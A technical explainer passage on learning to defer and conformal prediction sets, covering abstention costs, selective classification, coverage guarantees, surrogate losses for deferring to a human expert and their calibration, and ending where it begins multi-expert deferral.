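# Learning to defer and conformal prediction sets: dividing decisions between a model and a human expert

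## Abstaining, deferring and predicting a set of labels

Learning to defer and conformal prediction are two families of methods for sharing decisions between a statistical model and a human expert. Both start from a classifier, a model that assigns each case one label from a fixed list, such as a diagnosis for a photograph of skin or "fraud" or "legitimate" for a bank transaction. Classifiers and experts both make mistakes, often on different cases. Learning to defer trains a rule that sends each case to either the classifier or the expert. Conformal prediction produces a short list of labels for each case, sized so that the list includes the true label at a rate the user chooses in advance.

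*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a telehealth doctor who uses a computer vision model to help her examine photographs that patients send in. Suppose the model gives melanoma a probability of 0.55, psoriasis 0.35 and eczema 0.10 for one ambiguous photograph. The system could report melanoma, leave the photograph to the doctor without giving an answer, or give her a prediction set, here melanoma and psoriasis, to choose from. Giving no answer is called abstention if the rule for doing so ignores what happens to the case next, and deferral if the rule depends on how likely this particular doctor is to be right.

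### Scores and calibration

The probabilities in the example are softmax scores. A neural network computes one raw number per label, and the softmax function exponentiates each number and divides each result by their sum, so that the scores are positive and sum to one. This doesn't ensure that the scores match how often the labels are correct. A classifier is calibrated if they do match, so that among all the cases where it gives a label 0.8, that label is correct 80% of the time. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, call softmax scores heuristic at best, since modern networks don't produce calibrated ones by themselves. Engineers can adjust the scores afterwards using held-out data, for instance by dividing all the raw numbers by one fitted constant (temperature scaling).

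Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a classifier is useful. A classifier that gave every photograph the same probabilities, equal to the overall frequencies of the three diagnoses, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell one diagnosis from another.

### A fixed price for not answering

The classical rule for abstention comes from work on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow treated recognition as a statistical decision problem. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected total weight. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he derived the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

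In the form now standard, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs 0 and abstaining costs a fixed amount $c$. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that case $x$ has label $y$. If the classifier answers with its most probable label, the expected cost is the chance that this label is wrong, $1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$. Abstaining costs $c$ whatever the label is. So the classifier should answer only if

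$$\max_y p(y \mid x) \ge 1 - c,$$

and at exact equality the two choices cost the same. With $c = 0.2$ the bar is 0.8. The ambiguous photograph, at 0.55, falls short of it: answering would cost 0.45 in expectation against 0.2 for abstaining. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, follow most of the literature in keeping $c$ below 0.5, because with a higher cost the classifier would sometimes answer when it was more likely wrong than right. As for what the cost stands for in practice, *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of further medical tests and of routing a caller to a human representative.

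Chow's rule is optimal for the true probabilities, but in practice these have to be estimated. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each label. For example, an overconfident classifier might report 0.9 for a group of cases but be right on only 70% of them. With $c = 0.2$, it answers them all, with an expected loss of 0.3 per case, compared with 0.2 for abstaining. Charoenphakdee and colleagues argue that the rule needs only the most probable label and whether its probability is above or below $1 - c$. Their method trains a set of classifiers to determine this directly, without estimating the full probabilities.

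### A fixed share of cases answered

A different worry is that the user may have no idea what $c$ should be. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine setting the costs for an autopilot that disengages itself. Selective classification does without the price. It gives every case a confidence score, answers the cases above a threshold, and sets that threshold to meet a target: either the lowest error rate for a given share of cases answered, or the largest share answered for a given error rate. (Papers in this field call the share answered "coverage", a word with another meaning in conformal prediction.)

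Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the optimal strategy has the same form whether one fixes the cost of abstaining, the error rate or the share of cases answered. The model answers when the expected loss on a case is below a threshold and abstains when it is above, and it may choose at random when the loss is exactly at the threshold. A hospital that decides to automate 70% of its photographs therefore implicitly sets a cost of abstaining.

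Geifman and El-Yaniv started from a trained network and used its top softmax score as its confidence. Their procedure sorts held-out labelled cases by confidence and searches for a threshold by binary search. At each threshold it tries, it counts the errors among the answered cases, uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper limit on the true error rate, and moves the threshold to bring that limit close to the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, their network was 93.5% accurate when it answered everything. With a target of 1% error, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

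These results are from 2017. More recently, Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a selective classifier with an oracle that ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. If accuracy on all cases is $a$, the oracle makes no errors until the share answered exceeds $a$, and beyond that its accuracy is $a$ divided by the share answered. With that ranking, the CIFAR-10 network could have answered about 93% of the images without error. Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between real classifiers and the oracle to noise in the labels, the limited capacity of the model, bad ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the data after training.

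Surprisingly, they found that temperature scaling and similar calibration adjustments do little for a system that answers a fixed share of cases, because they rarely change how the cases rank by confidence. The adjustments matter a good deal under Chow's rule, where the threshold is an absolute probability. To improve the ranking, a designer needs a better confidence score, such as one that uses several models or richer features of the input.

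### What a constant cost leaves out

Neither method uses any quantity that describes the expert on individual cases. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats abstention as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant cost.

A constant $c$ can account for the expert's average accuracy. If the doctor's time costs 0.05 per photograph, on the scale where an error costs 1, and she misdiagnoses 15% of them, then $c = 0.20$ is a reasonable value. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives its break-even points for deferral from the same two quantities, the cost of review and the human error rate. But a constant can't reflect how the doctor's accuracy varies from case to case. Suppose the model's top probability is 0.7 on each of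 two photographs, and the doctor gets cases like the first right 95% of the time but cases like the second only 50% of the time. With $c = 0.20$, Chow's rule sends her both. Deferring the second photograph uses her time and lowers the chance of a correct diagnosis from 0.7 to 0.5. Learning to defer replaces the constant with a cost that depends on the case and the expert.

### From no answer to several labels

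Abstaining discards useful information in the classifier's output. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 don't settle the diagnosis, but the 0.10 for eczema is fairly good evidence against it. Ha (1997) described rules that reject only the least likely labels. Such a rule errs when it rejects the true label. Keeping more labels reduces these errors, so the trade-off is between the error rate and the average number of labels kept.

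The simplest such rule always keeps the top $k$ labels, but the set is then the same size for easy and hard cases, and the user can't choose the error rate beforehand. Conformal prediction lets the size vary. On photographs of everyday objects from awkward angles, with 20 possible labels, Cresswell and colleagues found that the top three labels included the true one 95.0% of the time, while conformal sets included it 94.1% of the time with an average of 1.68 labels.

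The most common version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out for a classifier $f$ that gives label $y$ the softmax score $f(x)_y$. The user picks a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, and then:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training. This is the calibration set.
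2. For each of them compute the score $s_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$, one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, put into the set every label $y$ with $1 - f(x)_y \le \hat q$.

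Suppose the calibration set has nine cases, with scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Since $(9+1) \times 0.8 = 8$, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. For the ambiguous photograph, the three labels score 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90, so the set is melanoma and psoriasis. A clearer photograph with probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 has scores of 0.10, 0.93 and 0.97, so its set contains one label. Nine cases are too few for a much smaller $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold would be the tenth smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity and every set contains every label.

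The guarantee is that, for a new case with true label $Y$ and prediction set $C(X)$,

$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit also requires that no two scores tie. The argument is short. Add the new case's own score, the one for its true label, to the nine. If the ten cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same in whatever order they come, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from first to tenth. It holds one of the lowest eight ranks with probability 8/10, and in exactly those cases it is no higher than the threshold, so the true label is in the set.

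This argument does not require a good classifier. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the result holds for small samples and for a model that fits the data extremely poorly. A bad model produces larger sets. If its scores are pure noise, the sets are random collections of labels, just large enough to contain the true label at the promised rate.

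The coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, which can fail. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, but a clinic's data may not be if it calibrates on last year's photographs and then changes its cameras. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage for a version of the method that weights the calibration cases. Coverage falls short of its target by at most a weighted sum of distances, each measuring how much the joint distribution of the model's errors changes when the new case is swapped with one calibration case. The bound is useful when the data drift slowly, but it guarantees little after an abrupt change.

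### What the average hides

The guarantee applies to marginal coverage, which is the average over all cases. Suppose the sets contain the true diagnosis 85% of the time for one group, which makes up 80% of a clinic's patients, and 60% of the time for the remaining 20%. The average is exactly 80%, so an 80% guarantee is met despite the lower coverage for the smaller group. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score above yields the smallest sets on average but tends to give hard subgroups too little coverage and easy ones too much. They describe an alternative score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. It adapts better to difficulty, though its formal guarantee still applies only to the average.

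A doctor would like conditional coverage, meaning an 80% chance that the set contains the correct label for patients with exactly these features. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), only the trivial set of all labels can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Coverage within groups chosen in advance is achievable but needs more data.

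Hullman and colleagues point to applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized", even though the coverage guarantee is an average over cases. They compare this mistake to misreading a 95% confidence interval as a statement about the one interval at hand. Readers also tend to forget that the guarantee averages over possible calibration sets. With nine calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.2$, a particular clinic's long-run coverage has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around 80%, compared with under 2 points with 500 cases.

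### When two are better than one

Someone still has to choose a label from a prediction set or decide a deferred case. The goal of both approaches is complementarity, where the human and the model together are more accurate than either alone.

A deferral rule that takes either the model's answer or the doctor's can be right only on cases where at least one of them is right. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 photographs and the doctor on 75. If the doctor's 25 errors include all 20 of the model's, no rule can get more than 80 right, so deferring can't improve on the model alone. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on about 5 photographs, and the limit rises to about 95. Reaching it would require a rule that picks the correct answer every time only one of them is right.

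Prediction sets loosen the condition a little, so that the model and the expert can err on the same case as long as they don't make the same error. If the model's first choice is melanoma, the doctor's is eczema and the truth is psoriasis, both are wrong alone. But a set containing melanoma and psoriasis rules out eczema, and the doctor may then get it right.

The doctor and the model are likely to make different errors, partly because the doctor knows things that aren't in the photograph, such as how long the patch has been there. Hullman and colleagues treat such outside knowledge as central to the case for keeping a human involved. They also object to measuring success by accuracy, as the definition of complementarity does. If a missed melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment, a doctor is right to follow up on melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, but her accuracy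 falls each time it turns out to be psoriasis.

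## Training a classifier and a deferral rule together

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the constant penalty for abstaining with information from the expert's answers. Each training case consists of the input $x$, the true label $y$ and the expert's answer $m$. Their method uses these cases to train a classifier $h$, which picks a label, and a rejector $r$, which assigns the case to the classifier if $r(x) = 0$ and to the expert if $r(x) = 1$. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel had introduced learning to defer in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag added a loss function for any number of labels and proved that minimising it leads to the best possible division of cases, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model.

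### The system loss and the optimal rule

The quantity to minimise is the error rate of the whole system. It consists of the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps plus the expert's errors on the deferred ones:

$$L(h, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[h(x) \ne y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x) = 0] \;+\; \mathbb{1}[m \ne y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x) = 1]\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

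The best rule follows from looking at one case at a time. If the classifier answers, its chance of error is $1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$, as under Chow's rule. If the expert answers, the chance of an error is $1 - a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the probability that the expert is right on cases like $x$. So the system should defer when

$$\max_y p(y \mid x) \le a(x).$$

Chow's rule sent the doctor both photographs with a top probability of 0.7, but this rule sends her only the one that belongs to the type she gets right 95% of the time.

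$a(x)$ is the expert's chance of being right given the model's input. The rejector has no access to what the doctor knows from outside the photograph, so it can use only her average accuracy on photographs that look like this one. Her extra knowledge raises that average, and can raise it above the accuracy of any classifier that uses only the photograph.

### Why training the classifier first can fail

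The rule compares two probabilities, and in 2019 Raghu and colleagues proposed estimating them separately. Their method trains a classifier in the usual way, trains another model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defers when the expert's estimated chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. This works with unlimited data and unrestricted models, because both estimates converge on the true probabilities. It can go wrong when the classifier is too simple to represent the true probabilities.

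Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and two labels. A straight line separates the labels well in the smaller group but not in the larger one, where some cases need a complicated curved boundary and the rest can be told apart only by someone with outside information. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly. Suppose the classifier and the rejector can each draw only one straight line. If the classifier is trained on all the cases, the larger group dominates the training, and the classifier's line will probably not separate the labels in either group. Deferring the larger group to the expert afterwards corrects the errors there, but the smaller group still has a bad classifier. The best pair uses the rejector's line to divide the groups, gives the larger one to the expert, and uses the classifier's line to separate the labels in the smaller one. This classifier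 would score poorly on any ordinary accuracy test because it is close to useless on most of the data.

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) derives bounds on how much training in stages can raise the error rate compared with training jointly, for problems with two labels. The bounds depend on the VC dimension of a model class, which is the largest number of cases to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. For any class of classifiers with VC dimension $d$, there is some population of cases and some expert for which training in stages gives an error rate at least $1/(d+1)$ higher. Classifiers with flat boundaries in ten dimensions have a VC dimension of 11, so their worst-case increase is at least 8 percentage points. For well-chosen model classes, the worst-case increase is also no larger than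 the rejector's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. A very rich classifier with a simple rejector therefore loses little accuracy by ignoring the expert during training, although the finished system may still need to defer.

### A loss that a network can minimise

Training can't minimise the error count directly. Each example adds either 0 or 1 to the count, so the count provides no useful gradient for training a network, and minimising it is computationally hard even in simple settings. Training therefore usually minimises a smooth function instead, called a surrogate loss. For ordinary classification, the standard surrogate is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label.

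Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more label. They add an extra output, $\perp$, to a network for $K$ labels and apply softmax to all $K + 1$ raw scores to get $p_1, \dots, p_K, p_\perp$. The system defers if $p_\perp$ is the largest.

To train this network, assign each of the $K+1$ possible actions its cost on a training case. Giving the true label costs 0 and giving any other label costs 1. Deferring costs 0 if the expert was right and 1 if the expert was wrong. The general form of the surrogate takes $-\log$ of each output and weights it by the difference between the highest cost and the cost of that action. The true label then has weight 1 and every wrong label has weight 0. Deferral has weight 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise, which gives

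$$\ell(x, y, m) = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

If the expert was wrong, the loss is plain cross-entropy. If the expert was right, it falls when the network raises its output for either the true label or deferral. The outputs sum to one, so the network can't raise both without limit.

The balance between them is easy to compute. Suppose that many cases look alike to the network, that 70% of them have label 1 and 30% have label 2, and that the expert is right on 80%. The average loss over these cases is

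$$-0.7 \log p_1 - 0.3 \log p_2 - 0.8 \log p_\perp.$$

This kind of weighted sum is smallest when the outputs are proportional to the weights. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one output to another leaves the loss unchanged, so the ratio of weight to output is the same for all three. The weights add up to 1.8, so the outputs are $0.7/1.8 = 0.389$, $0.3/1.8 = 0.167$ and $0.8/1.8 = 0.444$. Deferral has the largest output, so the system defers, which is correct because 0.8 is more than 0.7.

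In general the minimum is at $p_y = p(y \mid x)/(1 + a(x))$ and $p_\perp = a(x)/(1 + a(x))$. Dividing every output by $1 + a(x)$ doesn't change which is largest, so the system makes the same choice as the optimal rule on every case. The loss is therefore consistent, meaning that minimising it yields the best possible decision rule given unlimited data and an unrestricted model, two conditions that turned out to matter.

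Mozannar and Sontag also describe a version that multiplies the first term by a weight $\alpha$ in cases the expert got right. Setting $\alpha$ below 1 puts less emphasis on those cases when training the network to classify. Their proof of consistency covers only $\alpha = 1$.

### Experiments with simulated experts

The first experiment recreates a two-group problem of the kind that motivates joint training, in ten dimensions, with linear models, 1,000 training cases and 200 random versions of the data. With $\alpha = 0$, a setting the consistency proof doesn't cover, joint training beat the method that compares separately trained confidences by 6.4 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1) and matched an oracle that knew which case belonged to which group. With $\alpha = 1$ or 0.5, it only equalled the confidence method. Mozannar and Sontag think this is because the linear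 model still tries to fit the expert's cases and isn't rich enough to do that and adapt to the expert as well.

On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who is perfect on the first $k$ of the ten categories and guesses at random on the rest. Their deliberately weakened network was 90.5% accurate alone. Joint training beat the confidence method by 1.0 point averaged over $k$. The difference was much larger with little data. With 2,000 training images and $k = 5$, the joint system reached 70.1% and the confidence method 62.3%. They attribute this to the confidence method having to train two networks. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the average advantage was 1.6 points for most values of $k$. A system trained with a loss based on the 2018 work did worse. On CIFAR-10 it learned never to defer, because the classifier's training loss went to zero while the expert's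 stayed constant, so keeping the case always looked better.

The experiment that comes closest to having a real human expert uses CIFAR10H, which records fifty crowdworkers' answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. Picking one answer at random for each image simulates an expert who is right 95.2% of the time, from 91.0% on cats to 97.8% on horses. Mozannar and Sontag had such answers for only 5,000 training images, so they trained a model on these to predict where the expert errs and used its predictions for the other 50,000.

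The joint system was 96.3% accurate. It classified 52% of the images itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and deferred the rest to the expert. The confidence method was 95.1% accurate, about the same as the expert alone, but classified 79% of the images itself. The joint system was therefore about a point more accurate than the expert while using the expert for only about half the images, but it deferred more than twice as often as the confidence method. Comparing the two at the same deferral rate would be fairer. On 24,783 tweets, where the task was to detect hate speech and offensive language, the two methods were about equally accurate (92.9% and 92.4% with one of the simulated experts).

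### Estimates of expert accuracy above 1

At the minimum of the loss, $p_\perp = a/(1+a)$, so the expert's estimated accuracy is $a = p_\perp/(1 - p_\perp)$. In the worked example this is $0.444/0.556 = 0.8$. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so $p_\perp$ should never exceed 0.5. But softmax outputs can take any value up to 1, and an output of 0.6 implies an expert accuracy of 150%.

In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained a network with this loss on CIFAR-10, with an expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the other five. The network's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Rounding these estimates down to 1 left an expected calibration error (the average gap between the estimated probability and the actual frequency) of 7.6%, and the system rated the expert as certain to be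 right on a large group of images.

The deferral decisions can still be correct, because they depend only on which output is largest. The estimates matter when somebody uses the numbers themselves. For example, a clinic that can review only 10% of its photographs has to rank them by how much the doctor would help, and may also want to know how likely a deferred case is to end in an error.

Verma and Nalisnick's repair is to drop the softmax and train $K + 1$ separate yes-or-no predictions, one for each label and one for whether the expert will be right. Each raw score $g$ goes through the logistic function $\sigma(g) = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$, and the loss becomes

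$$-\log \sigma(g_y) - \sum_{y' \ne y} \log\big(1 - \sigma(g_{y'})\big) - \mathbb{1}[m = y] \log \sigma(g_\perp) - \mathbb{1}[m \ne y] \log\big(1 - \sigma(g_\perp)\big).$$

In the worked example, the ideal outputs are now 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. This one-vs-all loss is also consistent, and it reduced the calibration error to 3.0% in the same CIFAR-10 experiment. Accuracy didn't fall in the paper's tests on tweets, galaxies and skin lesions. However, the label outputs no longer have to sum to one, so the network doesn't give a proper distribution over the labels.

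Was softmax to blame? Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, proved that it wasn't. The same flaw affects every surrogate built in the original way from a loss that treats all $K+1$ outputs interchangeably. Label probabilities have to sum to one, whereas the expert's accuracy is a separate number between 0 and 1, and a symmetric loss ignores the difference. Their own version applies an ordinary softmax to the $K$ labels and estimates the expert's accuracy as

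$$a = \frac{e^{g_\perp}}{e^{g_\perp} + \sum_{j \le K} e^{g_j} - \max_{j \le K} e^{g_j}}.$$

If the exponentiated scores are 0.7 and 0.3 for the two labels and 1.2 for deferral, the labels get probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the expert's estimated accuracy is $1.2/(1.2 + 0.3) = 0.8$. Subtracting the top label's exponentiated score in the denominator makes this estimate exceed the top label's probability exactly when the deferral score is the highest. The loss is consistent, and the estimate can't go above 1.

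Cao and colleagues compared the three losses on CIFAR-100 with an expert who is 94% accurate on 60 of the 100 categories and guesses on the rest:

| Loss | System error | Share of images kept by the model | Calibration error for the expert | System error with at most 10% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 18.7% | 40.3% | 11.1% | 59.4% |
| One-vs-all | 19.6% | 70.4% | 7.3% | 31.9% |
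| Asymmetric softmax | 19.3% | 84.7% | 6.0% | 22.9% |

The original and asymmetric losses give almost the same error when access to the expert is unlimited, but the original defers 60% of the images and the asymmetric loss only 15%. A tight limit on the expert's time therefore severely degrades the original loss's results and barely affects those of the asymmetric loss. On ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted photographs with recorded human answers, the asymmetric loss also had the lowest error, 12.6% compared with 15.1% for the original and 14.2% for one-vs-all.

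### Failure within a restricted class of models

Another fix addresses the assumption that the model is unrestricted. Suppose a designer allows only linear classifiers and linear rejectors, and some such pair makes no errors. Minimising the loss over these pairs should then give a pair that makes no errors. This property is called realizable consistency, and ordinary consistency doesn't imply it.

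In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed two-label data for which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule can together be perfect. All the earlier methods they tried failed to find this pair, including the original softmax loss, the one-vs-all loss and the confidence comparison. The linear case matters in practice because engineers often retrain only the last, linear layer of a large pretrained network. Simple models also make more sense when every training example needs an expert's answer as well as a true label.

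Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Mozannar and colleagues proved that even if a perfect linear pair exists, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error rate clearly below 50%, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most theorists believe is false. Without deferral, finding a perfect linear classifier is easy when one exists. The proof uses an expert who always answers 0. A case then gets the label 1 only if the rejector keeps it and the classifier answers 1, so the pair has to learn the intersection of two half-spaces, which theorists already knew was hard.

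Although the problem is hard in the worst case, the same paper gives an exact method for data sets of moderate size. For training case $i$, let $t_i$ be 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the system defers and 0 otherwise. The classifier's contribution to the error count is $(1 - r_i)\,t_i$, a product of two unknowns, which solvers handle badly. Since both are either 0 or 1, the product equals $\max(0,\, t_i - r_i)$, which linear constraints can express. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which commercial solvers exist. A designer can add further constraints, such as a cap on the share of cases deferred or equal error rates across groups of patients.

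For larger data sets, Mozannar and colleagues propose a differentiable surrogate that is realizable-consistent for a wide range of model classes, including linear pairs. It was competitive with the earlier losses on non-linear models too. According to Mao, they could not determine at the time whether it is also consistent in the ordinary sense.

### Adding deferral to a trained model

Joint training has a further problem when consulting the expert carries its own penalty. Let $c_0$ be the penalty for one consultation, on a scale where the penalty for an error is 1. The optimal rule defers when the model's chance of error is at least the expert's chance of error plus $c_0$. In the worked example, the model's chance of error is 0.3 and the expert's is 0.2, so the rule defers if $c_0$ is at most 0.1.

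Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) showed in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that adding a deferral cost $c_0$ can make the surrogate loss hard to fit when there are many labels. The highest cost of any action becomes $1 + c_0$, so each wrong label, which costs 1, gets a weight of $c_0$ instead of zero. With many labels, these small weights add up. Suppose there are 100 labels, $c_0 = 0.5$, and the expert is wrong on a case whose true label is certain. The ideal output is then $1.5/51$, or about 0.03, for the true label and about 0.01 for each of the 99 wrong labels. The ranking is still correct and the loss is still consistent, but a network trained on limited data easily misranks outputs this close together. On CIFAR-100, with a small network deferring to a larger one, the small network's accuracy fell markedly as the deferral cost rose, even on its own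 training images. In the original formulation of the loss, the problem affects only cases that the expert gets wrong. The one-vs-all loss has a similar weakness.

Narasimhan and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first is to train with $c_0 = 0$, take estimates of the label probabilities and the expert's error rate from the trained model, and add the price only when applying the optimal rule. The price can then change without retraining. The resulting expected loss exceeds the optimal rule's by an amount at most proportional to the errors in the two sets of estimates, so a badly calibrated estimate of the expert's accuracy can directly worsen the decisions. They therefore train the label outputs with an ordinary softmax and the deferral output with a one-vs-all term. The second is to freeze the classifier and train a rejector on top of it, with the price affecting only the weights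 in the rejector's loss.

*Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that with a fixed classifier, one expert and no penalty for deferring, the rejector's task is ordinary binary classification. The rejector can learn only from cases where exactly one of the two is right, because otherwise it doesn't matter who answers. In the earlier example with independent errors, where the model was right on 80 of 100 photographs and the doctor on 75, both are right on 60 and both wrong on 5, which leaves 35 to learn from. If each were right on 95, fewer than 10 would be left. The more accurate the two are, the more expert answers it takes to learn which of them is better on which cases.

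A learned deferral rule does not always improve on a confidence threshold. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) considers one model passing cases to another, and finds that thresholding the first model's confidence is adequate if the second model's chance of error is constant. Learned rules can avoid the failures of confidence thresholds in other situations, but they may offer no benefit if the second model's outputs are hard to predict from the first's. The same should hold when a model defers to a person. If a doctor's mistakes follow no pattern visible in the photographs, a rejector has little useful information beyond the model's own confidence.

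*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for fixed models. It uses two reweighted versions of the data, one emphasising cases the model does well on and the other emphasising cases the expert does well on. The method trains a scorer to tell the two versions apart, and defers a case if it looks more typical of the expert's version. In practice, each training case counts once for the model and once for the expert, with weight $e^{-\ell/\gamma}$, where $\ell$ is the model's or the expert's respective loss on that case and $\gamma$ is the temperature setting. If an error has a loss of 1 and $\gamma = 0.5$, a correct answer has weight 1 and an error has weight 0.14. A case that only the expert gets right therefore counts about seven times as much towards deferring as towards leaving it to the model.

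Soen and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-100 and on collections of small medical images, using other neural networks, usually larger ones, in place of a human expert. On clean data, all the methods performed similarly. With mislabelled training data, rare categories or a specialised expert, their method usually ranked first or second, while simple confidence thresholds did extremely badly on skin images with a specialised expert. The method that came closest was a model that directly predicts the difference in correctness between the classifier and the expert. It performed best in two of the settings but failed badly in another, so the best method still depends on the data.

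### The need for expert answers

All the trained rules require the expert's answers on many cases with known labels. The true label in a medical data set may come from a laboratory test or a panel of specialists, but $m$ has to come from the doctor who will receive the deferred cases, so a hospital that hires a new radiologist has to collect answers from that radiologist.

Charusaie and colleagues compare joint and staged training when a small set of cases has expert answers and a much larger set doesn't. Staged training can fit the classifier on the large set and needs the small one only for the rejector, whereas basic joint training can use only the small set. If the model class contains the best possible classifier, staged training therefore has the better guarantee when expert answers are scarce. Joint training beat staged training by almost 8 points in Mozannar and Sontag's experiment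 with 2,000 images, but this doesn't contradict the guarantee because the expert had answered on every image. Their method of filling in missing answers, used on CIFAR10H, also lets joint training use the large set.

The bounds for both approaches require on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon^2$ expert-labelled cases to bring the system's error within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore requires somewhat more than four times as many labelled cases.

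Charusaie and colleagues propose reducing the number of expert answers needed by choosing which cases to show the expert. Their active learning scheme first queries the expert to locate the boundary between cases the expert gets right and cases the expert gets wrong, then uses that boundary to train a classifier and rejector. It needs fewer answers because another answer adds little where earlier ones have already established how reliable the expert is, but it still needs true labels.

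### The single-expert theory in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 theorists had largely moved from asking whether a loss is consistent to bounding how much a small error in minimising it can raise the error rate. Cao and colleagues had already proved such a bound for the asymmetric softmax. If training gets within $\delta$ of the lowest possible surrogate loss, the error rates of the system and of the classifier used alone are each at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$ above their optimum. With $\delta = 0.005$, that is 10 percentage points. The guarantee for the classifier alone is useful if the expert is sometimes unavailable, because the optimal deferral rule doesn't require the classifier to be accurate on deferred cases. Mao's thesis, from January 2025, proves similar bounds for specific classes of models, both for joint training and for rejectors added to a fixed model. When the cost of deferral is constant,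 the losses for fixed models are also realizable-consistent.

*When More Experts Hurt* (2026) lists remedies for the problem with a price per consultation, including the estimators of Narasimhan and colleagues and a later loss by Liu and colleagues that removes the unwanted weights on wrong labels within a single round of training. Much of the newer work concerns several experts. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) had already extended both the softmax and the one-vs-all loss to that setting.

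Soen and colleagues note that consistency proofs typically hold for one fixed penalty for deferring, and that theirs also holds for only one threshold on the score. In practice, though, a clinic trains a scorer once and then adjusts the threshold to match the doctors' available hours. Soen and colleagues' scorer performed well across thresholds in their experiments, but they leave a proof that covers several penalties at once to future work.

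## Dividing cases among several experts with limited time

A bank that screens account applications for fraud usually employs several analysts, each of whom can review a limited number of alerts a day. The analysts make different mistakes, and a missed fraud costs the bank far more than a false alarm. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) criticises existing learning-to-defer methods, using fraud review as its example. These methods chose the best decision-maker for each case separately, so an analyst who was better than everyone else would receive every case. They also needed every analyst's answer on every training case, so a team of $n$ analysts could get through only $1/n$ as many cases as it could by dividing them up.

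### A loss with a cost for each expert

The single-expert loss extends to $J$ experts if the network has one deferral output for each of them. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, define the quantity to minimise on a case as

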